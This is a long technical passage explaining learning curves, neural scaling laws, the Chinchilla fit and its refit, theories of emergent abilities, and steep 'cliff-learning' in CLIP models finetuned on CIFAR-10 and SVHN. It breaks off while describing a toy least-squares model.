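# Learning from few examples: power laws in foundation models trained from scratch and after finetuning

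## Learning curves, pretraining and what is meant by a cliff

A learning curve is a graph of how well a machine-learning method performs on new cases, plotted against the number of training examples. For large neural networks the curve tends to follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same proportion, so further improvement takes more and more data. When a model has first been trained on a huge general dataset, a step called pretraining, its error on a new task sometimes drops faster than any power law would over the first few examples. Wang, Zablotchi and colleagues (2023) named this pattern in *Cliff-Learning* and asked whether a model could learn as steeply without pretraining.

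### What a learning curve measures

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the learning curve to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. Ebbinghaus tested recall of strings the person had already studied, whereas machine learning researchers want to know how a model performs on examples it has not seen. A researcher draws n examples at random, trains a model on them, and measures its performance on a separate test set. Because one draw may be lucky, the researcher repeats this with other draws of the same size and averages the results. The learning curve shows this average for each n.

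Many papers on neural networks also use "learning curve" for a graph of performance against the number of passes through the data in a single training run. Viering and Loog call this a "training curve". The distinction matters because a sudden improvement partway through one run, with the dataset fixed, is not evidence about how many examples the model needs.

The steepness of a learning curve also depends on what the vertical axis measures. The error rate is the share of test cases the model gets wrong. Cross-entropy loss is finer because it averages −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A classifier that puts 40% on the right class and one that puts 90% on it may both count as correct, but their losses on that case are 0.92 and 0.11. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained image classifiers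 on growing portions of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Error fell with an exponent of 0.309 when only the model's first guess counted, and 0.488 when any of its top five guesses could be right. The cross-entropy exponent was 0.35.

A model is limited by its parameters and compute as well as by its data. Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes. If the model has too few parameters, extra data stops helping. In the speech-recognition tests of Hestness and colleagues, a model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) says that a learning curve, in the strict sense, describes the case where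 data is scarce but parameters and compute are unlimited. Researchers approximate this by making the model bigger as the dataset grows.

### A power law with a floor

The usual formula for the curve is

error = A·n^(−α) + E

Here A sets the height of the curve and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which remains however much data one adds. Suppose A is 1.6, α is 0.301 and E is 2%. With this exponent, ten times the data halves the part of the error above the floor.

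| Training examples | Part above the floor | Test error | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 42% | |
| 1,000 | 20% | 22% | 1.9 times |
| 10,000 | 10% | 12% | 1.8 times |
| 100,000 | 5% | 7% | 1.7 times |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 1.6 times |
| 10,000,000 | 1.25% | 3.25% | 1.4 times |

This invented exponent is close to the one for ImageNet. Hestness and colleagues found exponents from about 0.07 to 0.35 across translation, language modelling, image classification and speech, so it is near the high end of their range. With an exponent of 0.07, halving the error above the floor takes roughly 20,000 times as much data.

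Researchers usually draw such curves on log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. A power law without a floor is a straight line with slope −α on these axes. If there is a floor, the curve starts out nearly straight and then flattens. Its slope at any point equals −α times the share of the error that lies above the floor. In the example, that share is 95% at 100 examples and 38% at ten million, so the slope goes from about −0.29 to about −0.12. The share can only fall as data grows, so the curve never gets steeper.

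That last fact carries the definition of a cliff. Wang and colleagues prove it by taking the second derivative of log(error) with respect to x = log(n), which comes to

α²·A·E·e^(αx) / (A + E·e^(αx))²

and is never negative. So if a measured curve bends downward on log-log axes, no power law with a floor can fit that stretch, whatever the values of A, α and E. They call such a stretch cliff-learning. An error of 60% at 10 examples, 45% at 100 and 15% at 1,000 would qualify, since the first tenfold increase cuts the error by a factor of 1.3 and the second by a factor of 3.

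The error floor cannot be observed directly, so researchers have to estimate it. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) notes that exponents fitted to the raw error are smaller than those fitted after subtracting the floor. Subtracting too high a floor does more harm, because it makes an ordinary power law bend downward on the plot and look like a cliff. The definition of a cliff therefore works best on the raw error.

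A curve can also show diminishing returns on ordinary axes and still contain a cliff. For example, an error that halves with every 100 additional examples flattens out on ordinary axes but bends downward more and more sharply on log-log axes. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), the largest survey of irregular learning curves, measured curves for a range of mostly classical learning methods on 265 tabular datasets. It found that about 14% were significantly "ill-behaved", meaning that either error rose somewhere with more data or the curve broke the rule of diminishing returns on ordinary axes. Some showed an abrupt drop in error, which Yan and colleagues call a phase transition and which is a cliff in the sense of Wang and colleagues. But the 14% also includes curves that only got worse for a while, and it leaves out smooth exponential declines, so it is not an estimate of how common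 cliffs are.

### Three regions

Hestness and colleagues sketched the learning curve of a real application as three consecutive regions. In the small data region, the model has too few examples to do better than guessing. In the power-law region, each new example helps somewhat with unseen cases, and error falls along a straight line on log-log axes. In the irreducible error region, error levels off because the data are partly random or some labels are wrong.

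The evidence for the three regions is uneven. The power-law region appeared in every test they ran. The guessing region was clear in the ImageNet experiment, where models trained on fewer than about 25 images per class did about as poorly as random guessing among 1,000 classes, with an error near 99.9% and a cross-entropy of about 6.9 or more. They reached the error floor only on toy problems, not on any real application. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) later placed most existing large-scale applications in the power-law region and projected that reaching the accuracy experts wanted would take between 33 and 971 times more data, depending on the field.

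The transition from the first region to the second complicates the definition of cliff-learning. A curve that runs flat at chance level and then turns down into a power law has bent downward, so it technically contains a cliff. Any model that follows this path must therefore have at least one. Wang and colleagues make a similar inference. In an experiment on photographs of house numbers, they had not traced the curve back to its start, but they concluded that it must contain a steeper cliff at small n because error cannot exceed 100%. A downward bend is therefore a weak finding on its own. A stretch where error falls much more steeply than on the power law that follows is a stronger and more interesting finding.

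### Pretraining and the ways of using it

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and, apart from whatever its designers built into its structure, learns the task entirely from that task's own examples. The common alternative is to pretrain a model on a large general dataset, such as text from the web or images with captions, and then adapt it to the task of interest. A model meant to serve as the base for many such adaptations is called a foundation model.

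Full finetuning, the most thorough form of adaptation, continues training on the task's examples and lets every weight change. A linear probe keeps the pretrained model frozen and trains only a simple classifier on its internal features, the list of numbers the model computes from each input. The classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of these features, so 1,000 features and ten classes require about 10,000 new weights, whatever the size of the pretrained model. Because it has few weights to train, the probe needs few examples, but it can only use distinctions already present in the features.

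A pretrained model can also be used without any training on the task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, by describing a task in the prompt. In zero-shot use, the prompt contained only an instruction. In few-shot use, it also contained worked examples, typically between 10 and 100, and the weights did not change. Improvement from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. Brown and colleagues contrasted this approach with finetuning, which at that time typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task.

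Research on images uses "few-shot" differently. In this field, a 4-shot classifier is trained on four labelled images per class, usually as a linear probe. CLIP, an OpenAI model described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), allows a direct comparison between examples and instructions. It was pretrained to predict whether an image and a piece of text belong together. For zero-shot classification, it receives the class names as text, and the name that best fits the image becomes its answer. Zero-shot CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. Averaged over 20 datasets, it matched a 4-shot linear probe trained on its own features. A likely reason is that a class name specifies the intended concept directly, while a few photographs could illustrate many concepts.

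A log-log plot cannot show zero-shot performance, which belongs at n = 0, because a logarithmic axis has no zero. A pretrained model may already perform well before the plotted curve begins.

### Two meanings of "cliff"

The phrase "few-shot cliff" can refer to two different things, and pretraining has opposite effects on them.

In one sense, a cliff is a weakness of a method when examples are few. As training examples are removed, its performance at some point collapses toward guessing. Hestness and colleagues used the term "accuracy cliffs" in a related way, for cases where a model did no better than guessing even though it had enough data to be in the power-law region. They attributed these cliffs to badly chosen optimiser settings or to poor priors and initialisation, a prior being whatever a learning method favours before it sees the task's data. Pretraining supplies a different starting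 point, often a much better one, so it may remove a cliff in the sense of a weakness.

Wang and colleagues instead start with almost no data and add examples, and they call the steep drop in error that follows a cliff. A cliff in this sense is a strength, because the examples added there reduce error the most. In their experiments, pretraining produces the drop. A linear probe on a CLIP model learned to sort small photographs into ten classes about 1,000 times more efficiently than a model trained from scratch.

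Pretraining can be said to remove a cliff or to create one, depending on what "cliff" means. Suppose a from-scratch model on a ten-class task stays at 90% error until it has a few hundred examples and then improves slowly, while a pretrained model goes from 90% to 5% error within the first hundred. Pretraining has removed the few-shot cliff in the sense that a hundred examples are now enough, but it has also created a cliff in the sense of a steep drop in error. "Cliff-learning" refers only to the steep drop.

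### The question that Wang and colleagues left open

*Cliff-Learning* ends with two open questions. The first is what it means when two training methods improve at the same rate on large datasets. The second arises because finetuning a foundation model can improve performance faster than a power law, while foundation models themselves generally follow power laws in compute, parameters and data. Wang and colleagues ask whether a large foundation model could show "strong cliff-learning" while it learns from scratch, or whether "some sort of conservation principle" requires a large amount of data somewhere in the learning pipeline.

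The suspicion behind the second half is that finetuning curves undercount the data a model needs. Their horizontal axis counts only examples of the new task and leaves out the pretraining data. A model that masters a task from a hundred examples may be able to do so because it has already seen an enormous number of others. If so, pretraining has moved the need for data to an earlier stage rather than removed it.

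Learning curves are not mathematically required to be power laws. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) points out that if a model can represent the true rule exactly, and training finds the best solution, error can reach zero at a finite number of examples. So the question is about large general-purpose models and real data, where nobody can write down the true rule beforehand. The word "strong" also matters because any model that begins at chance must show some downward bend.

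Answering yes to the first half of the question would require a model with random initial weights, a realistic task, and a learning curve that for some stretch falls clearly faster than the power law it later follows, with no large dataset used in an earlier step. A conservation principle is harder to establish because it has to rule out every method, including untried ones. It is also less well defined, because Wang and colleagues don't quantify "a large amount" or say whether knowledge that engineers build into a method by hand should count as data.

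## Smooth power laws in models trained from scratch

When Wang and colleagues asked whether a model could learn steeply from scratch, the contrast they had in mind was the smooth improvement of foundation models during pretraining. Researchers have studied that improvement most closely in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit one formula to the final losses:

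L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the cross-entropy loss per token on new text. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. With unlimited parameters, A/N^α is zero, and the loss follows an ordinary learning curve in D that levels off at E.

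### The constants for language models

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) made such laws famous by showing that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and parameters. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the laws' influence to the many orders of magnitude over which they held, which let researchers predict the results of large training runs from small ones. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, as compute grows, model size should grow much faster than the dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with over 400 models and found that the two should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers often call the formula above the Chinchilla law.

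The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published did not fit their own data well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the colours of the points in a published figure, and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original fit was wrong because the software averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made it stop searching too early. Hoffmann and colleagues also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their constants implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted constants imply about 20, the ratio they had used to train Chinchilla. The exponents have standard errors of 0.02, but B is much less certain, with a standard error of 1,293.

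The table shows the refitted formula's results for four models. Compute is in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), using the usual approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2×10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2×10^22 | 0.357 | 0.066 | 2.240 |
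| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2×10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2×10^24 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

At a loss of 2.530, the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 8%. This rises to 14% at a loss of 1.955 and would be 16% at the floor.

The second and third models take the same compute to train, but the third does better because it uses the extra compute for both size and data. With compute fixed, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer tokens. This lowers the size term by α% and raises the data term by β%, so the best split has α·A/N^α equal to β·B/D^β. For the first model these are nearly equal, at 0.124 and 0.130. If every model uses the best split, the loss above the floor is also a power law in compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β), or about 0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of that loss.

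The fitted exponents depend to some degree on how researchers count parameters, even where a power law fits well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla study were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law under three readings of the counts, and neither the constants nor the 20-to-1 ratio changed meaningfully. Changing every model's count by the same fixed number mattered far more, and moved α between 0.199 and 0.481. Researchers make this kind of change when they decide whether to count the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. That choice explains part of the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann.

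Under the joint law, the loss cannot drop suddenly as D grows. If N stays fixed, the size term is a constant that raises the loss floor. If N grows as some power of D, the loss is a sum of two power laws and a constant. On log-log axes, this curve can only get shallower, because the steeper term shrinks faster.

But the formula cannot describe the very start of learning. Its predicted loss goes to infinity as D goes to zero, whereas a model that spreads its probability evenly over the 32,168 tokens in Chinchilla's vocabulary has a loss of only 10.4. Even with unlimited parameters, the refitted formula predicts a loss above 10.4 for datasets under about 3 million tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used at least 5 billion tokens, so their experiments did not come near this region. The formula may also fit poorly at larger scales. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4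 tokens per parameter, some with losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. The law is well supported where data is plentiful, but the evidence on cliff-learning comes mostly from settings where data is scarce.

### Forecasting larger models

A formula with five adjustable constants may fit existing runs well and still predict new ones poorly. In a stricter test, researchers fit the law to small models and record a prediction for large models before training them.

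Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, did this in particle physics. They trained models from scratch to sort jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, into 210 categories. They fitted the joint law to 136 small runs, each using at most 3×10^18 FLOP, and then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute. The predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

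The forecast was good, but "within one percent" is a poor measure of how good, because the measured loss fell only from 0.786 to 0.758, or about 3.5%, across the five large models. A forecast of no improvement would also have come within a few percent. The formula predicted a fall of 0.0240 and the actual fall was 0.0276, so it captured about 87% of the improvement. The runs also differ in that the small models were trained on each jet at most once, whereas the large ones went through the data about 2.8 times. The reported figure is training loss, which repetition can make misleadingly low.

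The fitted data exponent was about 0.06, far below the 0.37 for text, and the best split put most of any extra compute into data. The 20-to-1 ratio therefore does not hold for all neural networks. Uslu and colleagues could not determine the irreducible loss, because values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well. A law can apparently forecast across two orders of magnitude in compute even when it is unclear where improvement will stop.

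The results for language are more mixed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a related law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models with 60 to 600 million, including runs that repeated the same text up to 64 times. The typical error was about 8%, compared with 5% on the runs used for the fit. An 8% error matters more at larger scales. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, going from 30 million to 600 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter cuts the loss by about 38%, so the forecast would still be informative. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion cuts it by only 8%, so the error would be as large as the improvement.

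The choice of formula can matter as much as the data. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla law with one that couples model size and data. Their errors on the most distant predictions were nearly the same when both were fitted to a full grid of training runs, but the Chinchilla law's error was about six times as large when they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found published scaling estimates hard to reproduce and estimates from small models unreliable. But in its own experiments, scaling laws appeared even at a few million parameters with careful tuning, though the paper advises caution in extrapolating them.

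Cherti and colleagues (2023) had already found scaling laws outside language, for models trained on pairs of images and text, such as CLIP. The pattern therefore also covers the pretraining of the kind of model that Wang and colleagues later used to show cliff-learning.

Public evidence cannot show whether the largest closed models still follow these laws, whether the exponent has changed at that scale, or how close those models are to the floor. Their developers do not disclose how much compute went into training, so outsiders cannot place the models on the horizontal axis. Test scores do not resolve this, because a higher score may come from moving further along the same curve, from better data that lowered the whole curve, or from additional training after pretraining. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also notes that performance on particular tasks has proved difficult to forecast from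 pretraining loss.

### Many sudden skills, one smooth total

The total loss can fall smoothly even if individual abilities don't improve smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a model learns many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Under this conjecture, the model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed quanta first.

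A small sum shows how this could produce a power law. Suppose every case requires exactly one skill, and that the skill ranked k is the relevant one in a share 1/(k(k+1)) of cases. That is half of all cases for the most common skill, a sixth for the next, then a twelfth, and so on. The model fails every case whose skill it lacks. Because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the share of cases it fails after learning n skills is

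(1/(n+1) − 1/(n+2)) + (1/(n+2) − 1/(n+3)) + … = 1/(n+1)

With 9 skills it fails 10% of cases, with 99 it fails 1%, and with 999 it fails 0.1%.

Now suppose the model acquires a skill after 100 examples that call for it. Among 10,000 training examples, the 9 most common skills each appear at least 100 times, and the error is 10%. With a million examples, the model learns 99 skills and the error is 1%. A hundredfold increase in data cuts the error tenfold, which is a power law with exponent 1/2. On the cases that require the 99th skill, the error stays at 100% until the model has trained on 990,000 examples, then falls to zero. This sudden drop barely changes the total error, because only about one case in 10,000 requires that skill.

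In the general version, the frequency of the kth skill falls as k^−(α+1). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with exponent α in the number of parameters. It falls with exponent α/(α+1) in the amount of data. Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which the input is a string of bits. Some of the bits select one of 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether a particular set of three bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With more data, the network solved more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent. Performance on each subtask improved abruptly, but the average across subtasks followed a power law close to the predicted one.

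They also measured the loss on individual tokens for Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes, which they explain by supposing that those predictions draw on several skills at once. That may well be right, but the same explanation could fit almost any gradual curve, so the language results support the theory much less than the results on the artificial task do.

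### Smoothness from the dimension of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) gives an older explanation that doesn't rely on separate skills. It assumes that a network represents its inputs with a fairly small number d of independent variables, called the intrinsic dimension of the data. The network then divides the space of those variables into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each.

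To halve the width of the regions, the network needs 2^d times as many of them, and so 2^d times as many parameters. If the approximation in each region is linear, halving the width cuts the error by a factor of 4 and the squared error by a factor of 16. With d = 2, four times as many parameters cut the loss by a factor of 16, so the exponent is 2. With d = 40, the same gain takes about a trillion times as many parameters, and the exponent is 0.1. In general the exponent is about 4/d. This would also explain why power laws continue over such long ranges, since in high dimensions even a modest gain in resolution takes an enormous increase in scale.

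Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data. The distance from a new case to the nearest of D training examples shrinks only as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent is again proportional to 1/d. They found that the exponents stayed the same when image classes were merged into broader groups, but changed strongly when the images were altered or noise was added to them. This fits an explanation based on the structure of the inputs.

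The formula 4/d predicted the exponent well when one network learned to imitate another with a known number of input variables. It was much less accurate for GPT-type language models, where the measured exponent implied a dimension of about 53 but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. This is consistent with their theory, in which 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent because simple structure in the data can make learning faster.

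The two accounts are compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a model that contains both as limiting cases. But only the skills account explains why individual abilities might appear suddenly while overall performance improves smoothly.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more context. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the curves of GPT-2 and LLaMA style models that they trained from scratch on two collections of text, simple stories and Wikipedia articles. This is stronger evidence than fitting a formula to the curves afterward, although two collections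 are a small sample of language.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that generic features of training, rather than the data, fix the exponents, and that changes to the architecture or the data only move the curve up or down. Measured exponents vary, such as 0.06 for jets and 0.37 for text, which is difficult to reconcile with this view unless they belong to different classes or the measurements have not reached the regime the theory describes. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions how well existing theories that start from power laws in the data represent natural language.

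This dispute bears on whether a model trained from scratch can learn more steeply. If the statistics of the data determine the exponent, a better architecture might lower the loss curve without making it steeper. Sharma and Kaplan cite earlier measurements in which LSTMs, an older type of network, and Transformers, the type behind current language models, improved at similar rates, with losses that differed by a constant factor. But none of these theories proves that every possible method must have the same exponent.

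### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored near zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, but PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance. The paper plots performance against model scale, so its graphs are not strictly learning curves, but they raise a similar puzzle about sudden improvement.

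Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the tokens are independent, a model that gets each one right with probability p scores about p^10. The score is 0.1% at p = 0.5, 11% at p = 0.8 and 60% at p = 0.95, so steady improvement on each token looks like a sudden jump in the score.

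They tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared, though the models' outputs were the same. With more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models, appeared under two scoring rules: exact match with the correct text, and credit only if the model's top choice is the right option. That count does not establish the cause of each jump, because outsiders could not query most of the model families involved. For LaMDA, a Google model whose outputs were available, the jumps they examined disappeared under a continuous score.

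Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that cross-entropy was already improving at model sizes where accuracy was still near chance. They did not think this settled the matter, because it did not explain why accuracy began to rise sharply at a particular size or let anyone predict that size in advance.

Later work found jumps that better scoring does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions throughout pretraining. Performance began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when the score was the probability of the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in their random seed. Their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous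 score, so two otherwise identical models could end up with very different abilities. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. However, some of its evidence comes from training curves of single runs, not learning curves.

All-or-nothing scoring can also produce a cliff, as Wang and colleagues define it. The next table shows the error on ten-token answers when per-token loss halves at every step, as it would under a power law without a floor if data grew by a constant factor each time.

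| Loss per token | Error on whole answers | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.97% | |
| 0.4 | 98.2% | 1.02 times |
| 0.2 | 86.5% | 1.14 times |
| 0.1 | 63.2% | 1.37 times |
| 0.05 | 39.3% | 1.61 times |
| 0.025 | 22.1% | 1.78 times |

The improvement grows at every step, so the whole curve counts as cliff-learning, even though the underlying loss is a plain power law. But the improvement per step only approaches 2, the rate of the underlying loss, without exceeding it. Scoring of this kind can delay a power law and make its start look dramatic, but it cannot make any stretch steeper than the power law that follows.

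## Steep learning in finetuned image models and its cause

In the pretrained image models that Wang and colleagues tested, error falls much faster over the first examples than later. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this, because these models give only one answer per image.

### A linear probe on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, with 5,000 training images per class. Random guessing gets 90% of the images wrong, and people get 4.57% wrong. Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model pretrained on about two billion captioned images by LAION, a group that publishes open datasets and models. They trained linear probes on it with different numbers of CIFAR-10 images and plotted the median error of 50 trials.

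The curve bends downward until it reaches human error, by which point the error has fallen about 20-fold. Wang and colleagues estimate that finetuning reduces the number of training images needed by a factor of 1,000 compared with training from scratch. Since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, a reduction of that size within the dataset means that finetuning on 50 images or fewer gives the same error as training from scratch on up to 50,000.

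The factor of 1,000 is less certain than the bend. Wang and colleagues read the curves for the from-scratch networks off figures in papers from 2019 and 2021 instead of training the networks themselves. A stronger baseline would shrink the factor but would not change the bend, because the bend is in the probe's own curve.

Some of the bend comes from having ten classes, because a probe cannot predict a class it has no example of. In a random sample of n images, 0.9^n of the classes will be missing on average, which is 35% after 10 images, 12% after 20 and 4% after 30. A probe with perfect features would have exactly this error, which falls faster than any power law. So even with the best possible pretraining, the error would fall steeply over the first few dozen images.

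The proof that A·n^(−α) + E never bends downward on log-log axes requires the floor, E, to be zero or more. If E is negative, the curve can bend downward and look like a cliff. For example, 0.5·n^(−0.3) − 0.05 gives errors of 45%, 20%, 7.6% and 1.3% at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, and each step reduces the error by a larger factor than the last. But the same formula predicts an impossible negative error after about 2,150 examples. Anyone who fits a power law to a steep curve should check the sign of the fitted floor.

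### Three CLIP models and four ways to use them

To find out what the cliff depends on, Wang and colleagues compared three of OpenAI's CLIP models on CIFAR-10. Each model cuts an image into square patches, and the number in its name is the patch width in pixels. B/32 is the weakest, B/16 has smaller patches, and L/14 is a larger network with the smallest patches. They used each model in four ways.

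| Method | What it does with the pretrained model | Behaviour with many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trains one linear layer on frozen features | Levels off |
| Nearest neighbours | Gives a new image the commonest label among the three training images with the most similar features | Keeps falling |
| Deeper probe | Trains a small two-layer network on frozen features | Falls at the same slope as nearest neighbours |
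| Full finetuning | Starts from the best linear probe, then changes every weight | Falls at the same slope as training from scratch |

Error fell more steeply over the first few examples for the better CLIP models, but with many examples the slope depended on the method, not the model. A better pretrained model therefore lowers A and E but leaves α about the same. The lower A still helps with large datasets. If α is 1/3 and the floor E is negligible, halving A cuts the data needed to reach any given error to an eighth, however large the dataset.

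Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give some support for the late power law in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*. They finetuned small pretrained image models on 5% to 100% of each of four datasets and fitted error exponents from 0.33 to 0.59, with 0.331 on CIFAR-10. Their smallest CIFAR-10 set had 2,500 images, so they could not have seen a cliff that ends at much smaller sizes. Their fitted constants also call for caution, because the CIFAR-10 exponent for pretraining data is 10.1, which would mean that doubling the pretraining data cuts that part of the error about 1,100-fold.

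A linear probe cannot learn new features, so where its error levels off depends on the features it is given. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a linear probe on a model with seven billion parameters. Its 0.4% error is less than a tenth of the human error rate.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that methods with the same late slope learn by a similar mechanism. Nearest neighbours stores examples and looks them up, so the deeper probe, which has a matching slope, could also be memorising. But several theories of scaling laws hold that the structure of the data sets the exponent, and if so, methods that work in quite different ways could share a slope. The match is a reason to look inside the deeper probe, but it is weak evidence of how the probe learns.

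### The validation images that were not counted

Wang and colleagues trained all the linear probes with the same fixed limit on the size of the weights, so the probes did not need a validation set. Full finetuning needed one, because a network that trains for too long on a few images gets worse on new ones. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked the loss on another 10,000 labelled images to decide when to stop each run and which saved version of the network to keep. They left these images out of n, while acknowledging that strictly the images belong in it, so a finetuning result plotted at 100 examples used 10,100 labels.

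The validation images help choose the best point to stop a run, though they don't directly change the weights. An error of about 10% measured on 10,000 images is accurate to about 0.3 percentage points. Measured on 10 images, it would be accurate only to about 9 points, and the choice of stopping point would be close to arbitrary. So the finetuning curves show how well a model can learn from a few examples when a good stopping point is available, but they don't show that a few labels are enough. The headline result for the linear probe does not have this problem.

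Wang and colleagues thought a smarter stopping rule could do without a large validation set, but they did not test one. Later work makes this plausible for probes. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) chose its probe's two settings with only as many validation images as training images, and no average accuracy changed by more than 0.3 points. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that full finetuning beat every other method it tried, even on tasks with five classes and one image per class. But full finetuning worked well only after a search for separate learning rates for the pretrained network and the new classifier, and such a search also needs labelled data.

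### Where the cliff did not appear

Pretraining does not guarantee a steep curve. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear probe on BEiT, a Microsoft model that learned by filling in hidden patches of images. BEiT's curve on CIFAR-10 had no substantial cliff, although CLIP's curve on the same images was very steep.

CLIP failed on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs where the task is to name a digit. People get about 2% of them wrong. The linear probe on L/14, which had a long cliff on CIFAR-10, stayed much closer to a power law on SVHN. A plausible reason is that web captions describe what a photograph shows but rarely spell out a digit on a wall, so training did little to make CLIP's features separate a 3 from an 8.

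Full finetuning did better on SVHN, and the later part of its learning curve had a slope similar to that of training from scratch. But Wang and colleagues only inferred the steep improvement before it. These runs also used 10,000 validation images that were not included in the label count. Their SVHN results therefore do not demonstrate steep learning from a few labels.

Pretraining on a large image collection is not enough to produce steep learning, since BEiT was pretrained that way and did not learn steeply. The pretrained model alone does not determine steepness either, since the same CLIP weights gave a cliff in the learning curve on one dataset and almost none on the other.

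### Toy models of a cliff

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in problems simple enough to analyse. In one, the task is to learn a linear function of five inputs, y = v·x, where v consists of five unknown numbers whose squares add up to 1. The inputs are independent and normally distributed, and there is no noise.

Least squares fits a linear function to the examples. Each example gives one equation, so with fewer than five examples infinitely many linear functions fit. Suppose the method returns the one with the smallest weights. Then n examples determine the part of v that lies in n of the five dimensions, which on average accounts for n/5 of v's squared length. The expected squared error is therefore 1 − n/5. At five examples there are as many equations as unknowns, and the error is zero.

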